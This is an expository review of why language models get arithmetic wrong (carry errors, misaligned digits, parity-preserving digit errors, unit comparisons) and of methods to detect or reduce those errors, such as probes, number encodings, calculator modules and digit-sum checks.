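Suppose a model has to compute 48 × 37, which is 1,776. If it relied only on a noisy code for size, its answer would be slightly too high or too low, and the last digit would be right only by chance. If it handled the digits separately, it could get one wrong and the others right. If it kept only the parity of a digit, the wrong digit would differ from the right one by 2, 4, 6 or 8. If it misjudged a carry, a digit would be off by one.

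| What the model loses | Typical error | Possible answer instead of 1,776 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything but a rough size | small relative error | 1,749 |
| One digit | any change to that digit | 1,476 |
| One digit except its parity | a digit off by 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 1,756 |
| A carry | a digit off by one | 1,876 |

A single wrong answer proves little because it can fit several explanations. The answer 1,766, for example, is within 1% of the correct value and has one wrong digit, which is off by one. It is also off by exactly 10, as it would be if the model had combined the right last digit with a poor estimate. Researchers therefore count many errors and compare them with chance. If a wrong digit were chosen at random from the other nine, it would have the right parity in 4 of 9 cases (44%) and be off by one in 20% of cases.

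A carry error can make a digit off by one. Noise in a circular digit code would do the same, because consecutive digits are neighbours on the circle. But carry errors should be most common where the digits further to the right nearly produce a different carry, since the carry depends on those digits.

### Misjudged carries in addition

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for this pattern in 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They propose that the model does not compute the carry directly as a whole number. It estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down. For a given column, the carry potential is

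Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + ...

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum of those two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds column in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole part, 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the answer starts with 6 (it is 651).

If the estimate is slightly noisy, the carry is wrong only when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. At 1.51 this takes an error of about 0.5, but at 1.98 an error of 0.02 is enough. For normally distributed noise, the probability of a wrong carry is

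P(error) = Q(d/s) + Q((1 − d)/s)

Here d is the fractional part of Φ and s is the standard deviation of the noise. Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than z standard deviations above its mean, which is 50% for z = 0, 16% for z = 1 and 2.3% for z = 2. The estimate drops below the whole number under Φ with probability Q(d/s), which makes the carry too small, and reaches the next whole number with probability Q((1 − d)/s), which makes the carry too large.

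With s = 0.1, for example, the error rate is about 31% at d = 0.05, because Q(0.5) is 0.31 and Q(9.5) is practically zero. At d = 0.5 it is 2 × Q(5), which is below one in a million.

The measured error rates followed this pattern. They rose steeply near whole numbers and were lowest about halfway between them, a shape that Wen and colleagues compare to a bathtub. For sums of three numbers, the best fit had a noise level s of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. The noise grew to about 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. The table shows the error rates that the formula gives for these values of s.

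| d | Three numbers (s = 0.05) | Four numbers (s = 0.12) | Five numbers (s = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.9% | 33.8% | 42.1% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 20.2% | 34.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% | 4.8% | 21.3% |
| 0.50 | practically 0 | 0.003% | 4.6% |

In sums of five numbers, even the safest columns are wrong about once in 22 times. The curves were similar for Gemma 3 4B (s about 0.07) and for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers (s about 0.05). The first and last columns of a sum did not follow the curve.

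One of their examples is 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401, which equals 1,315,288,899,060. The model wrote 1,315,289,000,060, which is off by less than one part in ten million. To the right of the millions column, the numbers add up to 899,060, so the carry potential for that column is 0.899 and the correct carry is 0. The model wrote 9 instead of 8 in that column, as though it had carried 1.

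Wen and colleagues studied the fifth digit of the answer most closely, and 93% of the wrong digits there were off by one. The model seems to have added the column itself correctly in most of these cases. A probe identified the column's sum, out of 28 possible values, with 89% accuracy on a set in which half of the model's digits were wrong. Both results suggest that the carry is the main source of error.

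An intervention adds less support than it seems to. The researchers shifted final-layer states towards those for a higher or lower carry, and the digit changed after a smaller shift when Φ was close to a whole number. But the final layer determines the digit, so moving a state from the region for 4 towards the region for 5 would change the answer whether or not the model had estimated a carry potential.

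The formula also accounts for only part of the errors. If potentials are evenly spread, the average error rate per column is about 0.8 × s, or 4% for three numbers. Ten columns can receive a carry, so at most about 40% of the sums should contain an error, but Qwen3-4B got 72% wrong. The formula predicts where errors occur better than how many occur.

The noisy carry model improves on the rule of Baeumel and colleagues, in which a model looks one digit ahead and guesses if that digit leaves the carry open. The tens add up to 9 in both 256 + 142 and 251 + 140, so the rule gives a model a 50% chance of getting the carry right in each. But Φ for the hundreds is 0.98 in the first sum and 0.91 in the second, so the noisy carry model predicts that the second is much easier. If the units digits are random and s is 0.05, it predicts that a model gets the hundreds digit right in about 76% of sums whose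 tens add up to 9 when the units don't carry, and 68% when they do. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B did better than guessing, as the noisy carry model predicts, and scored between 71% and 86%.

### Long sums in larger models

Much larger models make the same kind of error. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. All became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made some errors at 20 digits.

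The researchers sorted the wrong answers by type. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These totals include any carry from further right, so the carry potential is between 0.9 and 1.1. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number left or right. For 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, shifting the first number one place left gives 5,679,006, more than eight times the correct sum.

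Carry errors and misalignment together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. A partial code for digits or size doesn't explain misalignment, because a model can have every digit right and still put the digits in the wrong places.

Tokenization may contribute to misalignment. The most common shift was three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, but one place for the Gemini models. GPT-5, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes, was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three.

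Close carry errors were largely independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. In random sums, about 19% of the columns add up to 9 or 10, so two 100-digit numbers have about 19 close carries. A model that got 1% of these wrong would make an error in about one in six such sums.

Some newer models do much better than the ones in this study on shorter calculations. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 multiplication questions correctly. The test uses seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. According to its write-up, no model solved the longest one in May 2025. But that earlier run used a rounded value as the correct answer, so it could have marked an exact answer wrong. Models may also have seen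 the longest product in training, since it is a well-known curiosity. Seven fixed problems are too few to estimate a low error rate.

### Parity errors in products

Multiplication quickly gets harder for models as the numbers get longer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. Accuracy fell sharply as this product rose and was often close to zero above 100. A problem with two five-digit numbers and no zeros has a product of exactly 100, since all ten of its digits are non-zero.

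Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether the noisy carry model also explains errors in products. They gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit numbers up to a three-digit number times a four-digit one. The models had to write the answer directly after the equals sign.

The noisy carry model did not fit Qwen3.5-2B's error rates on products of two-digit numbers. The best fit had an R² of −1.74, which means it predicted the error rates worse than a constant would. This may be partly because carries are larger and vary more in multiplication than in addition. When a model adds three numbers, the carry potential stays below 3, but for 99 × 99 it reaches 17, because the tens column adds up to 170 (81 + 81, plus a carry of 8 from the units). Carries still made problems harder, since accuracy generally fell as more columns produced one.

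Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits followed a different pattern. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the right parity, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Of its wrong units digits, 89.8% had the right parity, compared with 79.1% expected by chance given the digits it tended to write. The chance rate is higher for units digits because three quarters of the correct products end in an even digit, and so do most of the model's answers.

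In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that most errors there come from accumulated carries, though only the longest products have digits in these columns.

The pattern for the tens digit varied widely between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
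| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama's and Gemma's wrong digits had the right parity only about as often as chance would predict. To test whether Llama's three-digit tokens were the reason, Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits, but the effect still did not appear. They suggest that Llama and Gemma may have been too inaccurate to show it. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, however, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits in those products still had the right parity.

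Bolton and colleagues conclude that the model encodes parity more robustly than the exact digit. But the parity of a whole number depends only on its last digit, so encoding whether the number is odd or even would not preserve the parity of the tens digit. The last digit and the remainder by 4 together do determine whether the tens digit is odd or even, because 10 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. A model that got both right but lost other information about the number would be off by a multiple of 20, as in 1,756 for 1,776. *Convergent Evolution* found that many models encode the remainder by 4 well in their number embeddings. Alternatively, the model could have a separate parity code for each digit. The error counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

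Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which Bolton and colleagues take as a sign that the model gets the general size right. It does, but it could do so without a separate code for size. A model that computes the leading digits correctly and makes its mistakes in the tens column will also have small relative errors. For example, an error of 20 in 1,776 is 1.1%.

### Comparisons that a probe gets right and the model gets wrong

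A model can also give a wrong answer even though its hidden state contains the right one, as Mistral 7B did when it compared numbers in different notations. Yuchi and colleagues tested seven open models and found the same gap in all of them between the model's answers and those of a linear classifier.

| Model | Model's answer correct | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | no access |
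| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.1% | no access |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the classifier learned from 8,000 labelled questions, while each model saw one worked example. Llama 2 7B, like Mistral, mainly copied the position of the correct answer in that example. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, Llama 2 switched from always choosing the second number to always choosing the first.

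More examples improved accuracy, but the models still often got close pairs wrong. With up to five examples, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were near chance on numbers within about 7% of each other, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got 75% to 85% of these pairs right. The models' accuracy tended to fall as the numbers got longer, but the classifier's did not.

Notation makes a large difference to accuracy. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. Llama 3 8B did get some same-notation comparisons wrong in Levy and Geva's test, but the two numbers in each pair differed in only one digit.

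*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 is asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it says this is incorrect and then, in the same reply, gives 13 as the correct answer. It rejects most small sums like this one. Since it writes the right number itself, a missing digit can't explain the wrong verdict, so not every error about numbers is evidence of a partial code.

### Comparing quantities with units

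To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model has to take both the numbers and the units into account. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tests this on seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured how close a comparison is by

M = log₁₀(r₁/r₂) + log₁₀(u₁/u₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and u₁ and u₂ the sizes of their units. If M is positive, the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so M is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models did well when M was far from zero, but their accuracy dropped sharply near it. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system.

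A model that converted both quantities to the same unit should prefer an answer more strongly the further M is from zero. To test this, the researchers fitted linear formulas that predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. The table shows the R² of three of them for the base version of Qwen3-4B on metric lengths. In close comparisons, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

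| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| The two parts of M separately | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

In close comparisons, the model's preference hardly depends on M. It depends mostly on two yes-or-no facts: which number is larger and which unit is larger. When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the first fact favours 110 cm and the second favours 1.2 m, so choosing correctly requires the actual ratios.

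Interventions supported this account. The researchers found the parts of the hidden state that best matched the number difference and the unit difference, and replaced them with the same parts from other questions. The answer changed as predicted more often than when they swapped the parts that best matched the two converted lengths. They acknowledge that linear formulas may miss more complicated strategies.

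### Which uses tolerate these errors

Most of these errors matter little in an estimate. If someone wants to know roughly what 48 items at 37 dollars cost, 1,756 dollars is as useful as 1,776. In a long sum, the effect of a misjudged carry depends on its column. In a ten-digit total, an off-by-one digit changes the result by more than 1% only if it is one of the first two. Misalignment is more serious, even for estimates, because it can make a total several times too large.

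A dose leaves less room for error. If the correct dose is 375 mg, a single wrong digit could turn it into 325 mg, 13% too low, or 475 mg, 27% too high. Checking a dose against a limit is also the kind of comparison that is hard for models. A dose of 1,150 mg is just under a limit of 1.2 g, but its number is larger because its unit is smaller. Marjieh and colleagues' test-tube task shows that models can also choose the wrong concentration, but it doesn't measure how often such errors would harm a patient.

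Accounts have to match exactly, so a 20-dollar error matters whether the total is 1,776 dollars or 10 million. Even a rounding error that might not matter in an estimate can stop a ledger from balancing. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five leading systems of the time, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 everyday calculation tasks from finance, health and other fields. They got 45% to 63% right. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation mistakes for 33%.

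In accounting, however, misunderstood concepts can cause more errors than arithmetic. In *SAHM* (2026), a set of Arabic-language questions on finance and Islamic law, confused or misunderstood concepts accounted for 47% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on accounting questions, while calculation mistakes accounted for only 5.6%.

Relative error doesn't matter for an identifier, such as an account number, because a wrong digit in any position points to a different account. Models usually copy identifiers instead of calculating them, but they can make copying errors too. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes miscopied a sum that its own code had computed. Even if a model copied each digit with 99.9% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would miscopy about one sixteen-digit number in 63.

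## Detecting and repairing digit errors

Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, makes mistakes on about 1% of three-digit additions with sums below 1,000, and almost all of its wrong answers have a wrong hundreds digit. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tests whether the model's hidden state shows such an error before the model writes the answer. Other researchers have tried to prevent errors by changing the state, the training or the way numbers enter the model. In practice, large models mostly rely on written intermediate steps and external calculators.

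### Comparing two readings of one state

The method applies two probes to the model's state at the equals sign. An output probe predicts the hundreds digit the model is about to write, and an answer probe predicts the correct one. If they disagree, the method reports an error. For 327 + 471 = 798, it would report an error if the output probe predicted 8 and the answer probe predicted 7.

The researchers trained the probes on 560 additions and tested them on 240 others, chosen so that the model got about half of them wrong. In the last layers, each probe was right more than 90% of the time. The best detectors were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single small neural network that predicts directly whether the digit is wrong did about as well as pairs of probes. Results for Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, were similar.

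To check whether the answer probe was adding the two numbers itself, the researchers trained probes to read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, which worked with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should then have found the sum at layer 5 too, but the correct hundreds digit became readable only in much later layers. They cautiously conclude that the later states hold partial and noisy information about the result, which the model's output step may not fully decode.

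A detector with 95% accuracy on a balanced test can still give mostly false warnings in normal use, where errors are rarer. Gemma would get about 104 of 10,000 such additions wrong. If the detector were right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, it would flag 99 of those errors and 495 of the 9,896 correct answers, so only about one warning in six would be justified.

The detectors also worked in longer solutions. The researchers took addition problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, inserted new three-digit numbers and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on plain additions were right on about 85% of these steps. When the model wrote its solutions freely, the best detector was right 72% of the time.

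The researchers ran the single neural network on 685 of the structured steps. When it flagged a step, they added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the language model redo the equation. The network flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the most effective remarks, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct answers unchanged. When asked to calculate step by step, it corrected only 11. Since roughly half of the 685 steps were wrong, the network probably missed almost half of the errors, and the model corrected only about 6% of all the errors.

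### Steering towards the known answer

Štefánik and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by changing the state itself. For each number y from 0 to 999, they constructed an artificial vector e_y that their wave-based probes read as y. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they mixed its state h with the vector for the correct answer:

h′ = α · h + (1 − α) · e_y

With α = 1 the state is unchanged, and with α = 0 the artificial vector replaces it completely. In tests on three models, the intervention corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors, depending on the layer.

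This repair requires the correct answer in advance, so it isn't usable in practice. The researchers also changed the state only when the model was wrong, and they report the results for the best value of α at each layer. Even at the best setting, more than half of the errors remained. The experiment is evidence that later layers can turn a clean wave pattern into the right output. It is weaker evidence that imprecise waves caused the errors, since inserting the right answer might help whatever the cause was.

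A real repair would have to find the correct answer in the model's internal state. In Llama 3.2 3B, probes read the correct result from at least one layer in 26% of the wrong multiplications and 94% of the wrong divisions. But without already knowing the answer, nobody could tell which layer to trust. Checking many layers also makes a chance match more likely. If each of 28 layers had an independent 5% chance of a match, at least one would match 76% of the time.

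Štefánik and colleagues also looked for layers that often turned a correct result from the previous layer into a wrong one, and removed one such layer at a time. Removing layer 4 raised accuracy on multiplication from 90.4% to 92.9%, but removing either of two other layers did not help. For division, all three removals reduced errors, by 27% to 64%. Once the layer has been chosen, this method doesn't require the correct answers, but removing a layer affects everything else the model does. The researchers doubt that it would work widely.

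### Fine-tuning with a probe loss

During training, the correct answers are available, so researchers can use them to improve the state. Yuchi and colleagues did this for comparisons between numbers in different notations, where their probes had done much better than the models' own answers. They trained each model to minimize

L = L_text + 0.02 · L_probe

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the written answer. The second measures how badly a linear classifier, placed 90% of the way through the layers, identifies the larger number. Reducing the second term trains the layers up to that point to make the comparison easier for the classifier to read. The table shows accuracy on 1,600 new questions with the same wording as the 8,000 used for training.

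| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the probe loss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.06% | 95.19% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.69% | 99.31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 86.69% | 89.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.19% | 99.00% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87.75% | 90.25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.44% | 94.56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 96.44% | 95.81% |
| Average | 91.61% | 94.83% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, since the average before any fine-tuning was 57.33%. About half of the further gain comes from a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Llama 3.1 got ten more questions wrong and Llama 2 got two more right, but differences this small could be due to chance.

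Adding a loss for the size of each number did not help, presumably because the probes already recovered sizes well on these prompts. Yuchi and colleagues expect more room for improvement on scientific papers, but they tested the method only on artificial questions. It is unknown whether better comparisons would also mean fewer wrong digits in calculations.

### Storing the whole value in one token

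Another approach is to give the model a complete number from the start. BitTokens, a scheme introduced by Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, represents every number as one token whose vector contains the number's bits. It uses the 64-bit format in which computers normally store decimals:

v = (−1)^s · (1 + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + ... + b₅₂/2⁵²) · 2^(E − 1023)

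Here s is the sign bit, E is the exponent and b₁ to b₅₂ are the bits of the significand. For 375, which is 1.46484375 × 2⁸, they are:

| Part | Number of bits | Value for 375 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0 | positive |
| Exponent | 11 | 10000000111 (1,031, or 1,023 + 8) | at least 256 and below 512 |
| Significand | 52 | 01110111, then 44 zeros | the exact place in that range |

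The exponent on its own encodes a number's rough size, and the significand supplies the detail. The position of the parity bit depends on the exponent. It is the eighth bit of the significand for 375 but the twelfth for 4521, because 4521 lies between 2¹² and 2¹³.

Each bit becomes a 1 or a −1 in the token's vector. Kreitner and colleagues also include the bits of the number's reciprocal, here 1/375, so the model can treat division as multiplication. To output a number, the model predicts a probability for every bit, and a threshold of 0.5 turns these probabilities into zeros and ones.

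A wrong bit can change several decimal digits at once. If the last bit of the exponent is wrong, 375 becomes 187.5, and if the first bit of the significand is wrong, it becomes 503. Training gives all bits equal weight, so it does not fully reflect the size of such errors. If the correct answer is 7 (0111 in binary), an answer of 8 (1000) has four wrong bits and an answer of 3 (0011) has only one. Training therefore penalizes 8 more heavily, although 8 is closer to 7.

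Two earlier schemes also use one token per number. xVal multiplies a learned vector by the number, but it has to scale all numbers into the range from −5 to 5 so that the model's normalization doesn't erase their values. FoNE uses sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten. Kreitner and colleagues point out that these waves make addition easy, because adding numbers means adding angles, but multiplication has no similar shortcut. To multiply, a network would have to recover the digits from the waves, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back.

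They compared the schemes by training models of 117 million parameters from scratch on text and six number tasks at once. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits. The table shows how often the answer was exactly right and how many tokens an average multiplication took.

| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three digits per token | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 31.5 |
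| One digit per token | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 49.7 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 8.3 |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 7.9 |

The encoding only partly explains this success. The models also started with easy problems and moved on to harder ones as they improved. Without this ordering, the share of a product's digits that BitTokens got correct before the first error fell from 99% to about 39%, below the 48% for one digit per token under the same conditions.

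Models using BitTokens also did badly at averaging a list of numbers. They got about 53% of the digits correct before the first error, compared with 97% for models that wrote one digit at a time. Kreitner and colleagues think this is because a model that writes several tokens gets several passes through the network and can refine its answer as it goes, while a single-token answer has to be complete after one pass.

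Number embeddings can also be added to existing models, though the results so far are mixed. *GeoNum* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds them to Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. For each digit position, its encoding stores the digit together with everything to its right, so 3456.78 becomes 3.45678, 4.5678, 5.678 and 6.78. It also represents the part after the decimal point as a position on a circle. The paper describes the encoding as continuous, but under its formula, the units entry falls from 9.9 to 0.1 when the number rises from 9.9 to 10.1.

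On high-precision additions, GeoNum raised the share of the 3B model's answers within 0.1% of the correct value from 35% with ordinary fine-tuning to 52%. On a third, harder set of problems, that share rose from 39% to 45%, but the share within 5% fell from 82% to 74%. An error of 0.1% is still large for exact work, since an answer of 232,064 could be off by 232.

The main drawback of these schemes is that they change how a model reads and writes text. A separate program has to find the numbers, and storing only a number's value loses the difference between 1.5 and 1.50. Account numbers are especially difficult because they lose their leading zeros. The 64-bit format also cannot store every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,992, so it could change the last digit of a sixteen-digit identifier. Kreitner and colleagues leave most of these problems to future work and have not tested BitTokens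 in a large model. The eight large models they examined, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all still split numbers into several tokens.

### A calculator inside the model

Dietz and Klakow kept Llama 3.1 8B's tokens and added a calculator after its first layer. One trained component uses attention to collect the digits of both numbers and the operation from all the tokens of the question, so no single position has to hold a complete number. An ordinary calculation then runs on the same chip as the model, and another trained component feeds the result into the positions where the model writes its answer.

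The module, called IGC, has 17 million parameters, and the rest of the model stays unchanged. It reached 98% to 99% accuracy on the four basic operations with numbers of up to five digits. Since the calculation is exact, the remaining errors must come from reading the question or writing the result.

Training is more complicated than usual because the calculator works with definite digits, so the training signal cannot pass back through it to the component that processes the question. Dietz and Klakow therefore had to label every training example with the correct numbers and operation. Each example contained exactly one calculation, and the module ran once, when the question ended, so a problem with several steps would have to be split up. In their tests, the module did not disturb other tasks, but they had not yet tried it on complex word problems.

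### Written steps and external tools

A model that writes out its work does not need a complete internal code for the result. For 592 × 392, it can write

592 × 400 = 236,800

592 × 8 = 4,736

236,800 − 4,736 = 232,064

Once 4,736 is on the page, later positions can get its digits through attention, so no hidden state has to carry the whole calculation. Kreitner and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-5 by comparing its lowest and highest reasoning settings on numbers with up to 15 significant digits:

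| Task | Correct, lowest setting | Tokens | Correct, highest setting | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 21 | 34.4% | 19,709 |

The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that closed models used them anyway. More reasoning did not help every model this much. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on multiplication rose only from 20.6% to 42.2%, even though it used nearly 12,000 tokens per problem at the highest setting.

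Written steps help only if the model copies digits correctly from one line to the next. If it copies 4,736 as 4,763, the subtraction gives the wrong answer, 232,037, even if every calculation is right. The risk grows with the number of digits copied. If the model copies each digit with 99.9% accuracy and errors are independent, only about 37% of solutions that involve copying 1,000 digits would have no copying errors.

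An external calculator shortens the work, and its result is exact for the numbers it receives. But the model still has to recognize that it needs the tool, copy the numbers into the request and copy the result into its answer. If it sends 529 × 392 instead of 592 × 392, the calculator returns 207,368, which is correct for the request but wrong for the original problem. A model can also miscopy the result, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with sums that its own code had computed.

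### Checks that cover different digits

A quick check of an answer usually tests only part of the number, so it can miss an error elsewhere. Suppose a model answers 232,864 for 592 × 392, with an 8 instead of a 0 in the hundreds place. This answer passes two quick checks because neither tests the hundreds digit. It lies between 500 × 300 = 150,000 and 600 × 400 = 240,000, as the product must, and it ends in 4, as it should because 2 × 2 = 4.

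The remainder after division by 9 depends on every digit. Every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 592 add up to 16, which leaves 7, and those of 392 add up to 14, which leaves 5. The product 592 × 392 must therefore leave the same remainder as 7 × 5 = 35, which is 8. The digits of 232,064 add up to 17, which leaves 8, but those of 232,864 add up to 25, which leaves 7.

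This check catches any single wrong digit except a 0 in place of a 9 or the reverse. It misses changes that keep the digit sum the same, such as swapped digits or an extra zero:

| Wrong answer | Cause | Size | Last digit | Remainder by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232,864 | wrong hundreds digit | passes | passes | fails |
| 207,368 | 592 copied as 529 | passes | fails | passes |
| 2,320,064 | extra zero | fails | passes | passes |
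| 232,604 | 0 and 6 swapped | passes | passes | passes |

The remainder by 11 catches the swap in the last row, because it should be 8 but 232,604 leaves 9. If an answer has the right last digit and the right remainders by 9 and 11, any error must be a multiple of 990, because no two of 9, 10 and 11 share a factor. Ruling out those errors as well would require a size estimate accurate to within 495.

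A model that checks its answer without writing anything down may miss the errors it made in the calculation. *Convergent Evolution*, for example, found that linear probes could barely read the remainder after division by 9 from Llama 3 8B's number embeddings. Writing out the digit sums avoids this problem because each step then involves only small numbers. If the model used a calculator, a program can catch every copying error, including swapped digits, by comparing the digits in the question with those sent to the calculator, and the digits in the calculator's result with those in the answer.
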